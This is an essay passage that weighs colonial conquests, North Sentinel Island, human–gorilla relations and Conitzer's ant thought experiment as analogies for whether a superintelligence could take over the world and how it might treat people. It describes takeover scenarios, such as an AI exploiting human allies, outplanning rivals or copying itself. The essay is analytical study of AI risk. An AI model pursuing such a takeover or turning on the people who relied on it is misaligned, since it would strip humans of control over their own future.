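Kokotajlo thought technology was only part of the explanation. If Cortés had given his weapons to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they probably wouldn't have conquered Mexico. The Europeans also had experience with such ventures. They knew when they could break a promise and whom they could turn against each other, while the Inca emperor let Pizarro approach, and Pizarro took him hostage. They succeeded while fighting among themselves, and Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him. An AI might likewise need to be only somewhat better than its opponents at planning, persuasion and learning as it went.

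Readers objected that disease explained much of the conquerors' success. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might be possible only in times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long histories. Events in Mexico partly support him, since Cortés was ruling through a captive emperor before smallpox arrived. But Cortés then lost the city and retook it only after the epidemic had spread. Pizarro found an empire already weakened by plague and civil war. Only Afonso clearly won without such help, but his conquests are the least like a takeover of the whole world, because he took ports and left most people in the region under their own rulers.

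Historians have also questioned how much the Europeans did by themselves. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall stressed the role of indigenous people on both sides. Publishers Weekly's review summed up his account of the conquest as "in many respects a civil war between natives". By Kokotajlo's own figures, between 80 and 200 local warriors fought beside each Spaniard in the final assault on the Aztec capital. Drawing on Restall's work, the Native American news outlet ICT noted that the Spanish needed decades to control the core of Mexico and Peru, and that revolts continued into modern times.

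Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* criticized Restall for sometimes attacking myths that few readers believe. Kokotajlo avoids the crudest of these myths. He counts the Spaniards' allies and denies that the Aztecs and Incas generally took the Spaniards for gods. But "a small force" is a misleading description of an army made up mostly of local people.

The importance of allies doesn't make the precedent more comforting, because the Spanish later ruled their allies too. The people of Tlaxcala joined Cortés to be rid of the Aztecs, and they succeeded, but the Spanish then broke their treaties with them. A government that relied on an AI to defeat its rivals could end up in the same position. Kokotajlo suggested that a takeover might begin as a conflict between people with AI advisers and people without them.

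The slow pace is more reassuring, because it gave the conquered chances to fight back. Manco Inca, whom the Spanish had installed as a puppet ruler, escaped and destroyed four columns of their reinforcements, though he failed to retake the Inca capital. People facing an AI might have less time, since it could copy itself rather than wait for reinforcements to arrive by sea.

Kokotajlo denied that he had picked only the successes, pointing out that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. But Afonso failed to take Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, in 1513, and the last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. These cases are consistent with his conclusion, because he claimed only that a small force can "occasionally" make such conquests.

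His conclusion is also only about power. These men had already decided to conquer, so their success is no evidence that an AI would want to conquer.

### What the colonisers wanted

Spanish colonists wanted gold, land, labour and Christian converts. They needed people to mine silver and grow food, which gave them a reason to keep the conquered alive, although they worked many to death. The British in Australia more often wanted the land, mainly for sheep, and the Aboriginal people living on it were in the way.

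For this reason Australia is the closest colonial parallel to Bostrom's argument. People who use the comparison point out that a society with better technology and organisation seized the land, remade it and treated Aboriginal values and institutions as negligible. They expect a superintelligence to treat all human values the same way. Estimates of the Aboriginal population when the British arrived in 1788 range from about 300,000 to more than a million. By 1900 the population was probably below 100,000. Disease caused many of the deaths, beginning with a smallpox outbreak near Sydney in 1789, but settlers and police were still carrying out massacres in the 1920s.

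The cattle stations of northern Australia, by contrast, depended on Aboriginal stockmen. Owners paid the stockmen little or nothing but often let their families stay on the land. In the late 1960s the law began to require equal pay, at a time when fences and helicopters were already replacing stockmen. Many owners then sent the families away because they needed the stockmen less, not because they had any new grievance against them.

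Still, the colonisers were not indifferent to human goods in the way a superintelligence might be. In 1511 a Dominican friar, Antonio de Montesinos, asked Spanish colonists on Hispaniola whether the people they were working to death were not human beings. Another friar, Bartolomé de las Casas, campaigned against forced labour for decades. In 1542 the Spanish crown passed laws to limit it, but settlers in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy who tried to enforce them.

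This history is alarming if one expects slight concern to save people. Some people on the stronger side cared a good deal, but for a long time they could not stop the killing because others stood to gain too much from it. Concern can also do harm. Australian officials took Aboriginal children from their families for much of the twentieth century, often claiming it was for the children's good. A machine with slight concern for people might be just as sure that it knew what was good for them.

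The same facts make the comparison a weaker guide to what an indifferent machine would do. Much colonial cruelty came from motives that a machine need not have, such as greed for status, racial contempt or a wish for revenge. An indifferent machine would not torture anyone to find hidden gold unless it needed the gold. It would also lack the concern that led some colonisers, such as Las Casas, to object to the cruelty. Such concern eventually helped to change laws, and nearly a million Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people live in Australia today.

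Settlers and Aboriginal people also had the same bodily needs, so they fought over the same rivers and grassland. A machine with different needs might be able to build elsewhere, but it could still come into conflict with people if both could use the same land. Shared needs also connected people. Colonists often depended on local knowledge to find food and water, and some had children with the people whose land they had taken. Colonists could recognise hunger and grief in others because they had felt both. A superintelligence might recognise them too, but it would have no such experience to soften its behaviour unless its training had supplied something similar.

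### A people left alone

North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, is a useful test because its inhabitants have survived beside a vastly stronger society. Perhaps one or two hundred people live there, and they usually meet visitors with arrows. India claims the island and could easily occupy it, but instead bans outsiders from approaching. When the islanders killed an American missionary who landed in 2018, the Indian authorities did not prosecute them.

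Britain controlled the area before India did. In 1880 a British officer, Maurice Portman, landed on North Sentinel Island with an armed party and carried off an elderly couple and four children. All of them fell ill, the couple died, and Portman sent the children home with presents. On nearby islands, where the British had built a penal colony, the Great Andamanese population fell from several thousand to a few dozen, largely because of disease.

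Britain and India have both had overwhelming power over North Sentinel and used it very differently. Power alone therefore doesn't determine what happens to the weaker side. Concern helps explain the difference, since Indian officials know that a common cold could kill the islanders, and they pay for patrols to keep boats away.

India also gives up little by sparing them. The island covers about 60 square kilometres, or roughly one part in 55,000 of India's land, and has little that anyone wants, so even a government that cared only slightly could leave it alone. On Great Nicobar, a larger island to the south, India plans a port, an airport and a new town, and campaigners fear for the Shompen people who live in its forests. India may protect one isolated people and endanger another because the second lives on more valuable land.

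North Sentinel is also unusual. Most peoples who met a much stronger society were not left alone, and few isolated peoples remain. The islanders' safety depends on laws they have never heard of and could not stop India from repealing.

### The gorillas' dependence on people

Bostrom made a similar point in his 2014 book. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. He argued that humanity's fate would depend on a superintelligence in the same way.

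The relationship between humans and gorillas is a good comparison for power. Human brains are built on a broadly similar plan to gorilla brains, yet they differ enough in what they can do that the gorillas' fate now depends on humans. Humans gained this power without a war, by acquiring tools, farms and cities, and eventually gorillas could do nothing to affect the outcome.

The comparison gives mixed evidence about motive. The number of mountain gorillas in the Virunga mountains of central Africa fell to about 250 in the early 1980s, then recovered to about 600 by 2016 with help from rangers, vets and tourists' money. The eastern lowland gorillas of the Democratic Republic of Congo have probably declined by more than half since the 1990s, partly because miners and armed groups hunt them for food. Hardly anyone hates gorillas, but they have fared much better near people who benefit from protecting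 them than near mines.

Even protected gorillas had no say in their protection, and people often care about them because they look and behave a little like us. A machine might not find people appealing for any such reason. But people have some influence over what a superintelligence would want, which gorillas never had over humans, so its motives are not yet settled.

### Conitzer's ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagined that ants had set our goals and made us serve them. He asked whether the ants would be happy with the result, whereas others use ants to ask whether machines would trade with us. He told the story as seven short memoirs by humans in the ants' service.

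In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They do exactly what an ant would think to ask for, so they never study disease, and the colonies collapse when an epidemic comes. In the second, the humans have more freedom, and killing anteaters rewards them with deep satisfaction. They cover the land with anteater farms, release the animals beside the colonies and kill them, usually before the anteaters have eaten many ants. The ants couldn't have foreseen this or understood it afterwards, because they have no concept of a farm.

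The next three memoirs restrict the humans to prevent such surprises. In the first, they may study disease in their spare time but not act on what they learn. In the second, they may only give the ants information. In the third, they may take only actions that an ant could recognise, so they can lead an infected ant away from its colony but can't use an antifungal drug. The colonies die in all three, although the humans know how to save them.

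In the sixth memoir, the humans may do anything except alter the ant hill, which is sacred. They fill the galaxy with laboratories devoted to protecting the ants on Earth, who never find out that other planets exist. In the seventh, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, it decides that ants would want to travel close to the speed of light.

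The thought experiment separates motive from understanding. The humans can help and are trying to do what the ants made them want, yet the ants still suffer when their instructions don't cover what humans can do. People might face the same problem with a superintelligence even if its designers had made it care about them. Conitzer concluded that many current methods for directing AI would probably not work well on a mind so far beyond ours.

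Conitzer acknowledged limits to comparing humans facing a superintelligence with ants facing humans. Ants didn't create humans, and both evolved, whereas people would design the machine. The gap might also be smaller, because a superintelligence might understand each subject only about as well as a brilliant person could after a lifetime of study. People could then follow its explanations with help. Conitzer doubted this, because people have gained little intuitive grasp of quantum physics in a century.

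Even if the gap is large, it matters that people, unlike ants, can think of the instruction "do nothing that we would hate if we understood it" and give it to the machine. The machine would still have to interpret it, so people might end up with something like the Council, but at least they would have asked for one. The sixth memoir is less bleak than the others because the ants keep the life they value for as long as the humans can protect it. Conitzer accepted that some people might settle for that.

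### Whether the fear is projection

Critics take the colonial comparisons as a sign that the fear itself is flawed. They think people whose ancestors conquered much of the world imagine that anything more powerful would do the same to them. The philosopher Stephen Cave argued in a 2017 essay that Western thinkers had long used claims of superior intelligence to justify ruling over women, slaves and colonised peoples. He found it unsurprising that a culture with this history would fear more intelligent machines.

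The critics are right about some of the history. H. G. Wells began *The War of the Worlds*, his 1898 novel about a Martian invasion, by comparing the Martians with the Europeans who had destroyed Aboriginal society in Tasmania. Stories like this probably still influence how people picture a superintelligence.

But where an argument came from doesn't settle whether it is true. A woman may worry about the wiring in her new house because her last one burned down, but she needs an electrician to find out whether the wiring is safe. We can check Bostrom's argument by asking whether a machine's goals could leave out human goods and whether those goals would give it a use for what people need. Neither question involves empire, and ruling people is not among the goals of his paperclip maker.

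The criticism is stronger against anyone who offers colonial history as the main evidence of what machines would want. Europeans wanted land and glory for human reasons, so their behaviour can't show that a machine would want either. Hopeful comparisons also project human motives onto machines, as when someone expects a superintelligence to protect people the way India protects North Sentinel.

Machines that learn from human writing may be connected to this history more directly, because their training text includes both conquerors' boasts and friars' protests. If such a machine behaved like a coloniser, or like Las Casas, the cause would be its training rather than a general law about how the strong treat the weak.
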